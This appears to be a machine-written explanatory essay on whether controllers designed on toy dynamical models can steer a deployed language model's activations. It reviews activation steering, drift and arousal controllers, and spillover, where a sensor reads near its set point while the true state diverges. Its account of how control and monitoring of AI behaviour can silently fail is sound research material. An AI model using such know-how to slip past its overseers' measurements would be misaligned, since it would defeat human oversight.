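# Can controls designed on toy dynamical models be applied to the activations of a deployed AI model?

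## Toy models, activations and controllers: the background

A toy dynamical model of an AI system is a small set of equations that a researcher writes to imitate how some part of the system's behaviour changes over time. The equations might describe a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user, or its distance from the manner its developer intended, including how fast that quantity grows and what reduces it. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, provides methods for designing a correction that keeps the quantity near a chosen level. The correction is easy to test on the equations. But the deployed system is a neural network, which computes many thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word it processes, and there is no guarantee that any of them behaves like the variable in the equations.

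### A controller for one variable

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a control engineering textbook, defines a dynamical system as one whose behaviour changes over time, often in response to something outside it. The system's state is the set of variables that is enough to predict what it will do next. For example, an astronomer who knows the planets' positions and velocities can predict their motion without a record of their past motion. A dynamical model consists of a state, a rule that gives the next state, and usually an input, which is a quantity that someone outside the system can set.

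A controller is a rule that turns a measurement of a system into an input to it. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature on the dial (the set point) and switches the heating on or off according to the difference (the error). Engineers call this a closed loop because the heating and the temperature affect each other. A boiler on a timer, which burns for two hours however warm the room is, runs in open loop.

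Let D stand for drift, in arbitrary units, and suppose that it obeys

D(next) = 0.9 D + 0.5

At each step, the drift D loses a tenth of its value and gains 0.5. Starting from zero, D goes to 0.5, then 0.95, then about 1.36. Growth slows because the loss increases with D, and D levels off at 5, where the loss equals the gain.

Suppose the designer adds a control input u = -0.3 D, which pushes back in proportion to the drift. The rule becomes D(next) = 0.6 D + 0.5, and D settles at 1.25, where 0.4 D equals 0.5. If the designer switches the control on when drift is 5, the next values are 3.5, 2.6, 2.06 and 1.74.

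The set point in this example is zero, but the controller never reaches it. Holding D at zero would take a push of -0.5 at every step to cancel the input, and this controller does not push when D is zero. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes this remaining error, called the steady-state error, as a general limitation of proportional control. Raising the gain (0.3 here) shrinks the error. But with a gain above 0.9 the drift jumps from one side of its resting level to the other, and above 1.9 the jumps grow without limit, so no stable gain brings the resting level below 0.25. The usual remedy is an integral term, which adds up past errors and keeps pushing until the error is gone.

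A constant open-loop push of -0.375 could also have reached exactly 1.25. The two designs give different results when the designer's equation is wrong.

| Resting level of D | Rule as assumed | 0.8 arrives per step, not 0.5 | 0.95 survives per step, not 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Constant push of -0.375 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| Feedback, u = -0.3 D | 1.25 | 2 | 1.43 |

Åström and Murray observe that engineers can often design feedback on comparatively simple models, because feedback tolerates error in the model, whereas inputs computed in advance need a more accurate one. This is probably the best reason for taking toy models seriously as a basis for control. Åström and Murray also note that feedback can cause oscillation or runaway behaviour in a system that had neither, and that it feeds sensor noise back into the system.

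But the table varies only the numbers in the rule, and the example depends on several other assumptions. There is only one variable, and the designer knows which one it is. The controller measures it exactly and without delay, and moves it directly, so an input of -0.3 lowers D by 0.3 and disturbs nothing else. The rule also stays the same at every step. Feedback gives much less protection when one of these assumptions fails. Suppose the sensor registers only half of the true drift. The controller then pushes half as hard, and D settles at 2 while the sensor shows 1, so anyone watching the sensor would conclude that the control was working better than the design promised.

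### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes one layer as

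x(next layer) = x + f(x)

where x holds the vectors of all the tokens so far and f differs from layer to layer. Each layer thus adds an update to what it receives. The update has two parts: attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then processes each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, draws the next token according to those scores, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again.

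Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They change with the input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. A reference to a model's "activations" is therefore vague unless it specifies a layer and a token. The activations at one layer and one token form a single vector, and people try to control vectors of this kind.

Attention also gives the network a memory. At each layer, the model derives three vectors from each token's vector, called the query, key and value. It compares each later token's query with all the earlier keys to decide how much of each earlier value to mix in. Serving software stores the old keys and values in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

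Normally, the software could rebuild everything in the cache from the text and the weights, but this is no longer true once someone alters the activations. If an operator shifts a token's vector halfway up the stack, the keys and values that later layers compute from it carry the shift, and the cache keeps them available to every later token. An intervention can therefore go on having effects after it ends. The 0.9 that carries drift forward in the toy equation is a crude counterpart, but the cache stores its traces separately for every layer and every token. The toy model also has only one number, whereas a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers passes about 131,000 numbers between its layers for each token, or 131 million over a text of a thousand tokens.

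### Three meanings of "next"

D(next) is the value of D one step later. In a chatbot, at least three things could count as a step: the next layer, the next token, or the next turn of the conversation. Farid separates three "clocks" of a language model, which are layers, tokens and training. Training isn't relevant here because the weights don't change while a model generates text. Farid's scheme leaves out conversation turns, but they must be included here because "drift over a long chat" normally refers to them. Layers and tokens are nested, since producing one token takes a full pass through the layers, and a single reply may take hundreds of tokens.

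Nguyen and colleagues treat layers as time, which makes control across depth a well-defined problem, but a network has few layers (Farid gives a range from 6 to about 100) and each applies a different rule. Farid therefore warns that ideas about long-run behaviour, such as a state that everything settles into, need to be replaced with finite-time versions when layers are the time steps. A drift that started at zero and followed the toy rule from layer to layer would reach only 2.3 of its eventual 5 by the end of a six-layer network.

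Treating each generated token as a step gives plenty of steps, but the state is then the whole text so far. Because the text gets longer at every step, the system never returns to an earlier state. A researcher can still say that a model has "settled" into repeating itself, but this describes only the most recent tokens.

If each time step is a conversation turn, a person intervenes at every step and can type anything. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a review of work joining the two fields, points out that users refine and correct their instructions from turn to turn while the model's internal state accumulates. The toy equation has to represent all of that with the constant 0.5.

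A controller also has to act at the time interval for which its designer chose the gain. If a researcher fits the drift rule to turns but applies the correction at every token, a 200-token reply receives 200 corrections within one time step of the toy model.

### Steering: how to push on activations

The method of intervention at issue is activation steering, which changes activations while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. Its basic formula is

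h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at some layer and token, α is the steering strength, and v is the steering vector, a direction that researchers associate with a behaviour. The remaining layers then process the steered vector h' as they would an unmodified activation vector.

The most common way to find v is the difference of means, which *AutoLexSteer* (2026) summarises. The researcher runs two sets of prompts through the model, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and records the activations at the chosen layer. Subtracting the second set's average activation from the first's gives v. In the simplest case, each set contains one prompt. For example, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Adding this vector changed a model's continuation of "I hate you because" from insults to "you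 are so beautiful". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts this single-pair method with the later practice of averaging over many pairs, which makes the result depend less on the incidental features of any one prompt.

Averaging does not remove incidental differences that all the pairs share. If the flattering examples also tend to be longer or formatted differently, the subtraction captures length and format along with flattery. *AutoLexSteer* treats this problem as central. What a steering vector represents therefore depends on the prompts, whatever its name, unlike the toy controller's drift variable, which its author defined.

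There is also no agreed unit for α. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the vector has length one and is added at layer 40, at every token position. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), vectors keep the length that the subtraction produced, and the experimenters add them only at the last token of the prompt. An α of 4 is therefore a different intervention in each paper. A push of -0.3 contributed -0.3 everywhere in the toy model, but in an AI model the same push can do different things in different places even with every convention fixed. Its effect on the output depends on the activations already present and on what later layers do with them, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes.

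Papers differ on whether steering counts as feedback. Nosrati and colleagues call it state-feedback control, although their formula adds a vector whose strength does not depend on the current activations. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that operate robots, describes holding selected activations at a constant value as open-loop, and control as closed-loop only when its strength depends on the gap between a target and the controller's current measurement. The second usage fits the thermostat, and under it adding a fixed αv is open-loop, like running a boiler on a timer.

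Closing the loop takes a measurement, and a natural candidate is how far h already points along v. If v has length one, this is the product v·h, and the toy control u = -0.3 D translates into

h' = h - 0.3 (v·h) v

The formula is close to an existing technique that Nguyen and colleagues call directional ablation, which uses 1 in place of 0.3 and so removes the whole component along v. It is therefore fairly clear how to write a toy controller into a network.

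The push immediately lowers the measured quantity by 30 per cent on any prompt, because the formula subtracts 30 per cent of it. That fall doesn't show whether the text the model goes on to write has changed. Testing for a change in behaviour requires measurements at a later layer or in the output, and the toy equation can predict those only if the network happens to follow it.

### Toy models and reduced models

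A small model can also be derived from the network itself. Åström and Murray describe model reduction as deriving a simpler, less faithful description of a system from a detailed one. For a transformer, this would mean perturbing the activations in various directions on particular inputs, recording how later activations respond, and using those responses to compute a small set of equations that approximates the network near those inputs. The resulting reduced model may have as few variables as a toy model, and their equations can look identical.

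Reduced models and toy models differ in where their numbers come from. A coefficient of 0.9 in a reduced model would summarise how the network responded, whereas the 0.9 in the drift example was chosen because it was convenient for illustration. A reduced model can be badly wrong on inputs unlike those used to build it, but a researcher can measure the error by running the network alongside it. A toy model can't be checked this way until someone decides which measurement of the network D represents. Loosely fitting the toy model's parameters to some transcripts helps less than one might hope, because a model with a few adjustable parameters can match data without describing the system that produced it. Åström and Murray open their chapter on modelling with Enrico Fermi's recollection of von Neumann's boast that four parameters were enough to fit an elephant.

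Farid uses the term "reduced-order models" for equations derived by analogy with physical systems, which are toy models in the sense used above. One of them treats a language model stuck repeating a phrase as a particle trapped in a well, and the randomness of token selection (the sampling temperature) as noise that may free it. The analogy works well as a description, since escape from repetition followed the law it predicts in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models. Farid then derived three controllers from it and tested them on GPT-2. One raised the temperature when a loop began, another rolled the text back to where the loop started, and the third adjusted the temperature by feedback. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

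According to Farid, the trap lies in the text already written, while the controllers act on the sampling. None of the three controllers acted on the activations, so the result does not show what an activation controller would do. It does show that a controller designed on a small model can act in the wrong place even when the model predicts the behaviour correctly.

Some work falls between the two categories. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) deals with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over repeated passes instead of writing it token by token. It assumes that a measured quantity p responds to steering as

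p(next) = γp + bα + d

where γ is the share that persists, b the sensitivity to steering and d a constant pull towards the unsteered answer. This is the drift equation with an input, and with γ = 0.9, d = 0.5 and no steering it too settles at 5. But the coefficients vary from one example to the next, and the equation applies only until the model has committed itself to the token that carries the answer. The equation is there to explain why a constant strength cannot suit every example and why a controller with an integral term can find the right strength for each. The controller does not need to know γ, b or d in advance. That is a more modest job than supplying the gain, and arguably one to which a simple equation is better suited.

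### What "deployed" adds

Unlike an experimenter, a company that serves a model to the public does not choose the prompts. Some users want code, others want comfort, and some try to defeat whatever control is in place. Sessions may run to many thousands of tokens, with a correspondingly large cache, whereas the designer computed v from short prompts. Users also write in languages that the prompt sets did not include, where the same behaviour might not lie along the same direction.

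The network also changes. A steering vector is specific to the weights it was computed from, and a new version of the model has new weights. The software that runs the model can also make a difference, even if the weights stay the same. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used a run with α set to zero partly to detect differences between its reference copy of the weights and the serving system that had produced the original responses. A controller also needs access to the activations, and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* acknowledges that its method does not work through an ordinary API that hides them. In practice, the model's operator would therefore have to run the controller.

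Suppose a designer chooses a controller, including its gain, on a toy model. An operator then replaces D with a number computed from the activations of a deployed network, and replaces u with a push along a steering vector. The question is whether the behaviour itself, and not only the number, settles near the level that the toy model predicts. The question is also whether it does so for users, session lengths, languages and model versions not used in the design, and without unacceptable changes in the model's other behaviour.

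## Simulations: toy models of AI behaviour and the controls designed on them

Researchers have published several toy models of AI behaviour, which differ mainly in how closely they are connected to a real language model. Some consist only of equations and plots. In others, researchers fitted the equations to recorded conversations or linked a simulated state to a live chatbot. The resulting controls act on the constants in the equations, the prompt, or the sampling temperature, not on a network's activations.

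### Severity drift

Some language models reason at length in text before they answer. A biased or toxic remark early in that reasoning could lead to worse remarks later. Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, reduces this worry to one variable, severity, written x, which runs from 0 to 1 and changes at an average rate of

μ(x) = αx(1 - x) - βx² + γ

The first term is self-amplification, in which existing severity produces more severity until it nears 1. The second is alignment damping, the restraining effect of safety training, which Carson assumes is stronger at high severity. The constant γ represents bias that appears spontaneously. Carson also adds random noise that increases with severity.

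The model also assumes that the next value of severity can be predicted from its current value alone. Carson concedes that this is only approximately true, since a language model can refer back to text from many steps earlier. The assumption allows the use of standard formulas from physics to calculate the long-run distribution of severity and the expected time until it first crosses a harmful threshold.

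Control in this toy model means reducing α or increasing β. Both parameters describe the AI's dispositions, so changing them is closer to retraining than to steering. Carson simulated some trajectories but did not fit the model to data, and says that doing so would require carefully controlled experiments and robust measures of severity.

Carson's central claim is that severity has a tipping point at α = β, below which it returns to near zero and above which it runs away towards 1. But the printed equation doesn't do this. Setting μ(x) to zero gives a single resting level between 0 and 1, close to α/(α + β). With β = 1 and Carson's value of 0.01 for γ, raising α from 0.9 to 1.0 to 1.1 moves the resting level from 0.48 to 0.51 to 0.53. Carson also expects recovery from disturbances to slow near the tipping point, but its speed hardly changes there in the printed equation.

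If β is raised slightly above α, severity settles just below one half, whereas a designer who trusted the tipping point would expect it to collapse. With α = 1, bringing severity down to 0.1 would take a β of 10. Other equations do have thresholds. For example, one could appear if amplification grew with x² and damping with x. Without data there is no reason to prefer either version, and they lead to quite different controls.

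### Four concepts and an anger variable

Wang (2025), in *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning*, is concerned with emotion in animals and people, and the simulation contains no language model. Its state is a set of valences, one for each unit in a small network of concepts. Positive valence favours approach and negative valence favours avoidance. At each step,

valence(next) = valence + sensory input + diffusion

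where diffusion spreads valence between connected active units and loses some of it on the way. Fixed limits stop any unit's valence from growing indefinitely.

The control is part of the equations themselves. Wang tracks a running average of the network's positive valence, and when the current total falls below it by more than a threshold θ, a variable called anger increases:

anger(next) = a × anger + max(loss - θ, 0)

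Here, a is the share of anger that persists from one step to the next. Anger slows the diffusion that drains positive valence, restores part of what the network has lost, and can weaken incoming pain. A second, local form of anger attaches to individual concepts.

Wang ran this with four concepts. Home and food were active in the first and third phases, and home, intruder and pain in the second. After the intruder's attack, the valence of home recovered to a peak higher than its peak before the attack. In the third phase, food was available again but restored no valence, because enough local anger remained to block the sensory input.

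The last result is the most interesting for control, since a protective mechanism outlasted the threat and hindered recovery. This would be hard to foresee from any one of the equations, and a simulation is a reasonable way to find such interactions. However, Wang's equations contain more than a dozen adjustable constants for a world of four concepts, and none of them is fitted to measurements of people or animals.

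### Tipping points derived from attention

Three papers start from models closer to the real network. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) models a single basic attention head, one unit of a transformer's attention mechanism, and derives a formula for when its output will switch from good content to bad. The vector B represents the good content and the vector D the bad. The head computes a weighted sum of the vectors so far, and the content whose vector best matches this sum comes next.

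Suppose the prompt gives B a lead of 0.6 over D. Each further B token is added to the sum and changes the balance in proportion to B·(D - B). If that product is positive, each good B token reduces B's lead. At 0.2 per token, the lead is gone after three tokens and the output tips from B to D. If the product is negative, the output never tips. In one worked example, the formula predicted a switch at step 10, which matched a numerical evaluation of the whole head.

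The proposed control is again text. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) reports that adding content to the conversation can bring the switch forward or delay it, and that the order of the content also matters. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) reports that the same formula works unchanged from GPT-2 scale up to a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. It also reports that replacing the bare head with a full transformer block shifts the switch by only about one step, although the multilayer perceptron in that analysis had random, untrained weights.

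These papers more plausibly describe something in the network than Carson's does, because B and D belong to the same vector space as the network's tokens. A researcher still has to decide which outputs count as good and bad and average them to get the two vectors. The formula forecasts when the output will change, which could help an operator time an intervention, but it does not specify a gain for pushing on activations.

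### Context drift and reminders

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted a drift equation to conversations with real language models. They ask how far a model's behaviour moves away from what the user originally wanted. Their D compares the model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which has the same conversation and the user's original goal. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows when the tested model favours tokens that GPT-4.1 rates as unlikely. From one conversation turn to the next,

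D(next) = D + g(D) + η - δ

where g(D) is the systematic tendency to rise or fall, η is noise, and δ is the effect of an intervention. The intervention is a reminder, a piece of text that restates the user's goal.

Dongre and colleagues ran two kinds of conversation. In the first, which lasted eight turns, a model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, and the user later asked for changes such as something more conversational and then a personal anecdote. The second used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations about shopping and flights, with the tested model playing the customer. In τ-bench the reminders came at turns 4 and 7. This schedule is open-loop control, since no measurement of D triggered a reminder. The paper doesn't derive the timing or wording of the reminders from the equation.

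Without reminders, D stayed within a band. With reminders, its average in τ-bench was 6 to 12 per cent lower, falling from 5.83 to 5.39 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 6.82 to 6.38 for Qwen 2 7B and from 6.88 to 6.07 for Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's o1 model, acting as judge, rated the conversations at 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 without reminders and 3.3 to 3.4 with them. The reminders apparently helped, and the improvement was larger in the judge's scores than in D. However, another table in the paper lists D below 0.6 and judge scores above 4 for a similar comparison, and the paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures.

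The evidence for the equation comes from Dongre and colleagues, who regressed the change in D on its current value (change = a + bD). They interpreted a negative b as a restoring force that pulls drift back towards a resting level of -a/b. The table below adds the share of D that carries over to the next turn under each fit, which is 1 + b. That share was 0.9 in the drift example at the start of this subject.

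| Model and condition | a | b | Share carried over | Estimated resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no reminders | 15.5 | -1.05 | -0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reminders | 15.8 | -1.01 | -0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reminders | 29.2 | -1.43 | -0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminders | 42.9 | -2.44 | -1.44 | 17.6 |

For the 70B model, almost none of D carries over from one turn to the next. If D were an independent random draw at each turn, a high draw would usually come before a lower one, so the same regression would find a slope of about -1 and explain about half of the variance. The fit for the 70B model without reminders explains 49 per cent, so the "restoring force" may be no more than regression to the mean. If so, a controller could achieve very little, because lowering D at one turn would not lower it at the next.

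The fitted rule in the last row is unstable. A deviation from the resting level changes sign and grows by 44 per cent at every turn, so a deviation of 1 would exceed 13 in size after seven turns. The paper counts this rule as support for an equilibrium because b is negative, but stability also requires b to be above -2. The unstable fit is probably an accident of having very little data. All the reported rank correlations are values that seven points can produce, which suggests that each line was fitted to the seven changes in an eight-turn average.

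The reminders also raised the 70B model's estimated resting level from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues describe the shift as consistently downward.

The finding that D stayed within a band depends on how D is measured, though not on the regression. The reference model, GPT-4.1, reads the same conversation as the tested model, so if both moved away from the user's goal in the same way, D would not show it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites several studies in which models followed instructions less well as conversations got longer, including one that found significant drift within eight rounds. D could therefore stay within a band in a conversation where the tested model followed instructions less closely over time.

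Even a well-fitted equation might apply to only one model. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) fitted classical equations for how people in a group influence each other's opinions to discussions among simulated personas. It scored opinions with a questionnaire whose rules did not depend on those equations, so the fits could fail. Under matched conditions, the drift from an assigned stance differed among the six language models it tested. An operator who replaced one model with another would therefore have to fit the equation again.

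### Gubernaut: simulated arousal and a live chatbot

Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, connected a toy state to four commercial language models. Gubernaut is a layer of software around a chatbot, intended to keep its replies calm when a user insults, provokes or flatters it. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first scores the user's message for emotional intensity I, from 0 to 1, and valence v, from -1 (hostile) to +1. The controller, which is ordinary deterministic code, then computes

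P = I × max(0, -v)

arousal(next) = arousal + gP - d

and keeps the result within fixed limits. An insult with I = 0.9 and v = -0.8 gives a provocation P of 0.72, whereas an equally intense but friendly message gives zero. Sharma has not published the gain g or the decay d. Because d is a fixed amount and not a share of the current level, arousal has no resting level between its limits. Steady provocation above d/g drives it to the top, and anything weaker lets it fall to the bottom.

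When arousal is high or a single message is hostile enough, the controller lowers the sampling temperature and gives the chatbot a fixed instruction to respond to the evidence and not mirror the hostility. The controller also instructs the chatbot to find a new angle when the conversation is repeating itself, and tells it that the tension is over once an attack has ended. With GPT-5.5, the controller used only instructions, because OpenAI's interface for that model does not accept a temperature setting.

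Arousal is thus a number in Sharma's program that does not measure anything inside the chatbot. The controller takes its inputs from the user's side of the conversation and does not directly measure whether the chatbot's replies are calm. Engineers usually call this feedforward control, although Sharma describes the system as a closed loop. A heating system uses feedforward control when it responds to the weather outside and not to the temperature of the room.

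Sharma compared GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 with and without the layer, and had all four models rate every reply's reactivity from 1 to 5. The main comparison used 17 single messages. The layer produced calmer replies in 15 of the 16 pairings of chatbot and judge, 13 of them with statistical significance. Sharma reports that the system missed the preregistered criterion of success in all 16. Gemini's replies, the most heated without the layer, improved by 1.12 to 1.80 points, Opus's by 0.55 to 0.67 and Grok's by 0.23 to 0.59. GPT-5.5's replies were already calm without the layer, and their improvement ranged from -0.04 to 0.18 points.

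These results are fairly good evidence that the layer has some effect, but weak evidence for the arousal equation, because arousal can't build up over a single message. Sharma also ran five scripted conversations of ten turns each, which do allow arousal to build up, and the replies were again calmer with the layer. However, the layer adds instructions, a written self-description and a lower temperature, and any of these might have been enough to make the replies calmer.

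An early practice run on other models came close to testing this by accident. A software fault dropped the valence score, so P was zero throughout and the controller never gave its calming instruction, but the run still passed its criteria. Sharma attributes the result to the rest of the package, including a calm default instruction. Sharma's priority experiment is a comparison with a chatbot that has a fixed instruction to stay calm and no controller, but Sharma had not run it when the paper appeared in July 2026.

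Sharma relies most on what happens after an attack. When the scripted user apologised, arousal, the toy variable, fell at every turn, by 0.065 to 0.08 for each of the three models with published values. The equation guarantees a fall whenever the message is not hostile, so the similar rates mostly confirm that Claude Haiku recognised an apology. The replies also stayed calm during these turns, which the equation does not guarantee. In an earlier version, the replies remained defensive after arousal had returned to normal, and Sharma fixed this by adding an instruction to the prompt saying that the tension was over.

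Gerpe's *The Pro-Action Operator* uses a similar design, in which six coupled thermostats form the simulated state and the prompt describes that state to a language model without prescribing an action. Gerpe tested it with models from three providers in repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate. The models' cooperation varied with the kind of opponent. As with Gubernaut, the simulated state can affect the network only as far as the model responds to text about it.

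### The missing state and transition rule

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (a different Wang from the one who simulated anger), gives an explicit warning about this kind of modelling. The paper studies unwanted preferences and instructions that linger in AI agents, and an appendix treats an agent's beliefs, preferences and tendencies as a point x that moves according to

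x(next) = f(x, input, noise)

If the squared distance between x and a contaminated resting point shrank on average by a fixed fraction at each step, apart from a bounded disturbance, stability theory would show, under some further conditions, that the agent ends up near that point. The same kind of argument would justify a controller, with a desirable resting point in place of the contaminated one. But nobody can check the conditions for a deployed system because, as Wang writes, "we have no access to the true state space or transition kernel" (the rule that gives the probabilities of the next state). Wang therefore doesn't conclude that the agent ends up near the contaminated point, and adds that some kinds of contamination persist in experiments while others fade, so this pattern can't be a universal law.

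The warning is slightly too strong if it is about the network alone. A company that runs a model has its weights and can record every activation, so it has a complete rule for getting from one token to the next. It lacks a way to measure "preference" or "arousal" from those numbers, and a rule for how such a quantity changes when users, tools and stored files also affect it. Reduced models at least replace the toy models' assumed coefficients with measured ones.

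A simulation can test whether a control idea is coherent even without the true state. It can reveal problems such as Carson's missing tipping point or the flaw in the first version of Gubernaut, which fed intensity alone into arousal. Sincere apologies are often intense, so in testing arousal rose when the user apologised. A few made-up scores on paper would have exposed the problem before anyone called a language model. Simulation can also show which parameters are worth measuring. In Carson's equation, the resting level depends almost entirely on the ratio of α to β, so a designer would learn much more from estimating that ratio than from a precise value of γ.

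Running a simulation many times cannot show that a network has a variable for severity or arousal, because the author put that variable into the equations. Researchers have reported emotion vectors in Claude models, which makes such variables more plausible, but finding a direction in activation space does not tell us how the activations move along it over a conversation.

A controller may also be unable to change one such variable without changing others. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) steered language models' internal states along valence, arousal and dominance, three dimensions psychologists use to describe emotion. It reports that the three are not strictly orthogonal, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the directions for arousal and valence each have length one and their dot product is 0.3, a push of -1 along arousal changes the valence reading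 by -0.3, even before the later layers respond. Sharma's equation has no term for this effect, and doesn't need one in a program that stores arousal as a separate number. The 2026 paper leaves two questions to future work: how emotional states change during a task, and how to regulate them adaptively. A controller that acted on activations would need an account of both.

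## Theory: when a controller built on a small model works on a large one

A push along arousal that also changes valence is one case of a wider problem. A controller acts on a whole system, but its designer has usually modelled only part of it. Suppose the designer describes a variable r by r(next) = a r + u, and let s stand for everything the model leaves out. The full system might then be

r(next) = a r + u + (effect of s) + (approximation error)

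s(next) = f s + b u

reading = r + c s

Here f is the share of s that persists from one step to the next, b is the amount of the push that reaches s, and c is the amount of s that the sensor picks up.

For the design to work as calculated, r has to be a state, meaning that its present value and the input are enough to predict its next value. The omitted s has to stay small and have little effect on r. The sensor has to read little besides r, so c must be small, and b must also be small so that the push moves little besides r. The approximation error has to stay small at the steering strength in use, since an equation that fits a gentle push may not fit a hard one. A system can still work when some of these conditions fail, but certain failures are much worse together than separately.

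### Spillover

Spacecraft engineers met this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. In a report to NASA, *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis*, Balas (1981) studied a proposed solar power station that would orbit the Earth. The structure would be so large and light that it would bend and vibrate in many patterns, called modes, with little natural damping. In theory, a full description needs infinitely many modes. The controller's model had to omit most of them, because a larger model takes the on-board computer longer to run, and late commands can make the vibration worse.

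But the sensors and thrusters are attached to the real structure. A sensor measures the total displacement at its location, including the part due to modes the model omits. Balas calls this observation spillover. A thruster also excites the omitted modes, which is control spillover. Together, the two kinds of spillover create a second feedback loop through the omitted modes. This loop can be unstable even if the designed one is stable.

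Two variables are enough to produce the effect. Let the modelled part follow r(next) = 1.1 r + u, so that it grows by 10 per cent a step without control. The omitted part follows s(next) = 0.9 s - u and fades without control. The sensor reads r + s, and the designer, who believes that it reads r, sets u = -0.6 times the reading. On the designer's model, r(next) = 0.5 r, so any disturbance halves at each step. The full system is

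r(next) = 0.5 r - 0.6 s

s(next) = 0.6 r + 1.5 s

| Step | r predicted by the design | Actual r | Actual s | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | -0.11 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | -1.43 | 2.14 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.02 | -2.41 | 2.32 | -0.08 |
| 8 | 0.00 | -2.52 | 1.50 | -1.02 |
| 10 | 0.00 | -1.53 | -0.19 | -1.71 |

The system swings back and forth, and the swings get larger. Its eigenvalues, which determine how its motion grows or shrinks, are 1 ± 0.33i. Their modulus is about 1.05, so the swings grow by about 5 per cent a step. Without control, r grew faster than this, but s, which was harmless before, now grows too. At step 6 the sensor reads almost exactly zero, the set point, while r is -2.41.

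The controller fails because each push adds to r exactly what it takes from s, so the next reading is the same whether or not the controller pushes. Changing the gain doesn't help, because stability requires both eigenvalues to be smaller than 1 in magnitude, and they always add up to 2.

Either kind of spillover would have been harmless alone. If the sensor read only r, r would halve at each step as designed, while s rose to about 0.9 and faded. If the push moved only r, s would die out by itself, and r would then die out too. With both present, stability depends on the product of their sizes. If the sensor picks up a fraction c of s, and each push moves s by a fraction b of its effect on r, in the opposite direction, the loop with gain 0.6 is stable as long as bc is below about 0.83. If b and c are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, well within the limit. A controller built on a small model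 therefore need not fail on a large system because of spillover, and such controllers work on aircraft and satellites.

Feedback can tolerate wrong coefficients. If r grew by 20 per cent a step instead of 10, the designed loop would have a factor of 0.6 and still be stable. Feedback also coped fairly well with wrong coefficients in the drift example. But this tolerance is a limited argument for relying on a toy model, because omitting a variable that the sensor picks up and the push changes is a different kind of error. Testing the toy model over a wide range of coefficients will never reveal it.

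Engineers can add residual mode filters to compensate for modes that the controller's model omitted. Balas, Hindman and Lesoinne (2005), in *Exponential Stability Of Controllers For Fluid-structure Interactions*, combine these filters with a controller built on a reduced model. *Disturbance attenuation in the Euler–Bernoulli beam* (2023) notes that either such filters or mathematical properties of the equations that describe the vibrating beam can guarantee stability under spillover.

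Something similar works in the two-variable example. Because pushes cancel out of the reading, the current reading equals 1.1 times the previous r plus 0.9 times the previous s. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous reading leaves 0.2 times the previous r. The controller can multiply this by five to get the previous r, then account for its own last push to get the current r. The rule u = -0.6 r then works as designed, but the calculation also multiplies sensor errors by about five.

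The remedy requires the designer to know that s exists, that it persists at 0.9 and that the push reaches it. Physics provides this kind of information for a beam, but for a language model someone has to measure it in the network. A toy model written by hand contains no such measurements. A reduced model is more useful here because the experiments that produce it can also record what else the push moves.

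Both leaks could arise in activation steering. Suppose an activation vector is h = r v + s w, where v and w are unit vectors with dot product 0.3. The reading v·h is then r + 0.3 s, so the sensor picks up part of s. When an operator adds αv at a layer, only r changes at that layer. But the next layer transforms the whole vector, which may turn some of the push into a change in s. The size and sign of that leak depend on the layer and the input.

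### What counts as the state of a language model

The state of a language model takes more care to define than the state of Balas's satellite. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the window of recent tokens, up to the longest text that the model accepts. Each new token joins the window, and the oldest drops out once the window is full. Because the model draws tokens at random, the current window determines only the probabilities of the next token. The paper therefore describes the model as a discrete-time stochastic dynamical system.

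This definition is correct for an unmodified model, since the weights and the tokens determine every activation. When the model is steered, the state also has to include the key-value cache, which may hold the effects of earlier pushes. If the controller has an integral term, the state also includes its running total of past errors.

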